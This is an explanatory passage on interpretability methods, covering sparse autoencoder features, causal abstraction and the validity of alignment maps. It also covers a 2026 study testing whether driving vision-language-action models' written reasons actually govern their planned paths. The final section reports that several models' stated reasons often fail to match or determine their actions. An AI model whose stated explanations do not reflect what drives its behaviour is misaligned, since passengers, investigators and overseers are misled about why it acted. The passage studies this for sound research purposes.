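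The features thus point to regions that matter, but no single feature determines the label. Sharma suggests that the evidence is spread over several features, in which case zeroing one leaves the rest of the evidence intact. If the same is true of a street classifier, an engineer who zeroes a "crossing stripes" feature and sees no change can't conclude that the classifier ignores stripes. Zeroing groups of related features would be a better test. The study covers only one network and eight hand-picked features, so it doesn't show how typical the result is.

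The names of features are uncertain too. In a transformer, patches exchange information, so a feature can be most active in one place because of something elsewhere in the image. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (2025) tested this by adding patches to a blank image. Adding them in order of estimated causal influence restored the feature's activation much faster than starting with the patches where the feature was most active.

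Even the right location may leave the meaning open, since colour and texture often occur in the same place. A changed class score doesn't settle this either, as Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, point out. They alter a feature in the activations h of a patch and turn the result back into a picture:

h′ = h + (γ − 1) z w

Here z is the feature's activation and w is its direction in the layer. Setting γ to 0 removes the feature and setting it to 2 doubles it, so we can see what appears or disappears.

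To test whether the reconstructed pictures help, the researchers asked a language model that accepts images to predict which of two new photographs would activate a feature more. On photographs of cars, with features from the vision network DINOv3, the language model was right 73.2% of the time after seeing images that activated the feature strongly and weakly. Adding the reconstructed pictures raised its accuracy to 74.3%. On ImageNet, the pictures lowered its accuracy from 76.9% to 76.2%. Showing it images that weakly activated the feature, which requires no intervention, helped considerably more.

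### Whether a simple model matches the network

*Causal abstraction* sets a standard for explaining how a network uses its influential features, beyond just listing them. Under this standard, a simple, human-readable model matches the network if we can pair the model's variables with parts of the network so that corresponding interventions lead to the same output.

The three-patch classifier allows a full test. A simple model of it might count the cues for a pedestrian, which are the person (P) and the stripes (S), subtract 1 if wheels are visible, and output "pedestrian" if the result is at least 1. This model gives the right label for all eight inputs. Suppose the network contains a unit that computes 3P + 2S. We pair its possible values of 0, 2, 3 and 5 with counts of 0, 1, 1 and 2.

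The unit's value is 5 for an image of a person on a crossing. If we copy that value into the network as it processes an image of a bicycle alone on an unmarked road, the score becomes 5 − 2 = 3, so the label is "pedestrian". In the simple model, the count becomes 2, subtracting the wheels leaves 1, and the label is again "pedestrian". The network and the simple model also agree on every other swap of this kind.

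In a possible rival model, the unit records only whether a person is visible, and the label is "pedestrian" if at least two of three conditions hold: a person, stripes, no wheels. This model also gives the right label for all eight inputs, so ordinary runs can't rule it out, but a swap can. If we copy the unit's value for a person on an unmarked road, which is 3, into an image of a bicycle on an otherwise empty crossing, the rival model predicts "pedestrian" because it now has a person and stripes. But the network's score is 3 − 2 = 1, which is too low for that label, because the copied value also erased the stripes.

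A trained network seldom stores a variable in one unit. Researchers therefore learn an *alignment map*, a reversible function that rewrites a layer's activations as a new list of numbers. They swap some of those numbers between two runs, convert the result back into activations, and count how often the network's output matches the simple model's. Most studies allow only linear maps, such as rotations.

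Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without such a restriction, any algorithm for a task matches any network that performs the task, under fairly mild assumptions. These are that each layer keeps all the information about the input and can lead to every possible output, and that the network is large enough to hold the algorithm's variables. The map can then compute each variable's value from the activations and convert any swapped values into activations that produce the required output, so in effect it can carry out the algorithm even if the network doesn't.

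The experiments used small networks and language models, not image classifiers. One task was to complete sentences in which one of two people gives something to the other. With a flexible map, an algorithm for this task matched language models with random weights in 100% of swaps. It also matched trained models that were too small to learn the task.

Those maps, however, produced low agreement when the test sentences contained names that were not in their training data. Sutter and colleagues accept that generalisation should therefore be central to such analyses.

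Geiger and colleagues build their reply on this. They accept that the network implements the algorithm in a minimal sense, since the map lets someone control the network's output. But they argue that a good explanation must also predict what the network will do in new cases, and a contrived map is unlikely to help with that. They cite evidence from language models that variables found with linear maps help predict behaviour on new variants of a task. For a pedestrian classifier, this suggests learning the map on city streets and testing it on country roads. They largely concede the objection, since they no longer treat matching under intervention as enough for an explanation.

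Restricting the maps to linear ones doesn't remove the problem either. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) trained a nearly minimal linear map that made a language model appear to follow the nonsensical rule that masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones. The map worked by joining two directions in the model's activations, one that distinguishes the subject's gender and one that controls the verb. A street classifier might likewise have one direction that distinguishes night from day and another that raises the pedestrian score. A map that joined them would make darkness appear to determine the label, even if the classifier never used darkness that way.

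The paper also gives a less artificial case, a model that adds two-digit numbers. The researchers found an apparent "carry the one" feature that controlled the answer when they swapped it, but deleting the two dimensions that contained it lowered accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%. They acknowledge that the model may have made up for the loss by other means, but the result suggests that it didn't normally use the feature to add. Anyone who finds a match by swapping should therefore also delete the supposed variable and check whether the network still performs the task.

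### Driving models that write out their reasons

Some driving models write a reason in words before they output a path. For example, a model may write that it will slow down for a pedestrian on the crossing. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, from October 2026, tests whether the path depends on this text. The paper covers planned movement, not object labels.

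Earlier research trained models with and without written reasoning and found that planning could remain strong without it, but this doesn't show whether a finished model's path depends on what it writes. To test that, the 2026 study edited the text written by four finished models and had each compute its path from the edited version, keeping the camera images the same. AutoVLA and ORION ran on 799 scenes from the DriveLM dataset. AutoVLA also ran on 349 events from the PhysicalAI-AV dataset, as did Nvidia's Alpamayo-R1 and Alpamayo-1.5.

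Any change of wording can shift the path a little, so the researchers subtracted the effect of a paraphrase:

effect = D(path after the edit, original path) − D(path after a paraphrase, original path)

D is the average distance between corresponding points on two paths. The table gives each effect as a percentage of how far the path moved when the researchers blanked the cameras.

| Model and dataset | Text deleted | Text replaced by filler | Decision from another scene | Decision rewritten | Decision negated |
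|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 19% | 17% | 1% | 8% | 1% |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 26% | 17% | 4% | 10% | 1% |
| ORION, DriveLM | 7% | 8% | 1% | −1% | 4% |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 7% | 1% | 2% | 15% | 3% |
| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 0% | 3% | 14% | 19% | 18% |

The presence of text affects AutoVLA and ORION more than its meaning does. Changing the meaning of ORION's written decision had no more effect than paraphrasing it. Alpamayo-1.5 responds to the meaning under all three edits of the decision. It differs from Alpamayo-R1 only in its additional reinforcement learning, which probably strengthened the link between the text's meaning and the model's output.

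Blanking the cameras is a drastic change, so even 19% may be a substantial shift. A weak response to false text can also be desirable. If someone changes the text to "the road is clear" while the cameras show a pedestrian, the car should still brake. But if the path hardly depends on the stated reason, that reason can't be why the car took it, though a passenger or investigator who reads the text may assume it is.

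The researchers also checked whether the unedited text agreed with the path. For scenes in which the model had written that it would move left or right, they recorded which side the path ended on.

| Model and dataset | Path ended on the stated side |
|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 187 of 202 (93%) |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 66 of 74 (89%) |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 59 of 121 (49%) |
| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 71 of 155 (46%) |

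AutoVLA's text predicts its path well, but changing the text's meaning has little effect on the path, probably because the camera images determine both. Changing Alpamayo-1.5's text does affect its path, but the path ends on the stated side no more often than chance. This measure may understate how well the Alpamayo models' text matches their paths, because the text often describes small nudges within a lane. If the lane bends right, a car that nudges left may still end up to the right of where it was heading.

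In a final experiment, the researchers edited the camera images to remove the object a model had named in its stated reason, then ran the model again. They did this for 157 objects named by Alpamayo-1.5, 164 by Alpamayo-R1 and 104 by AutoVLA. The new text no longer mentioned the removed object, so the stated reasons change with what the cameras show. The path didn't always follow the new text. In one scene, Alpamayo-1.5 had written that it would nudge right because of a stopped truck. With the truck removed, it wrote that it would nudge left because of another vehicle, but its path stayed almost the same. The researchers found such mismatches by inspecting the outputs and reported no overall rate, so it is unclear how common they are.
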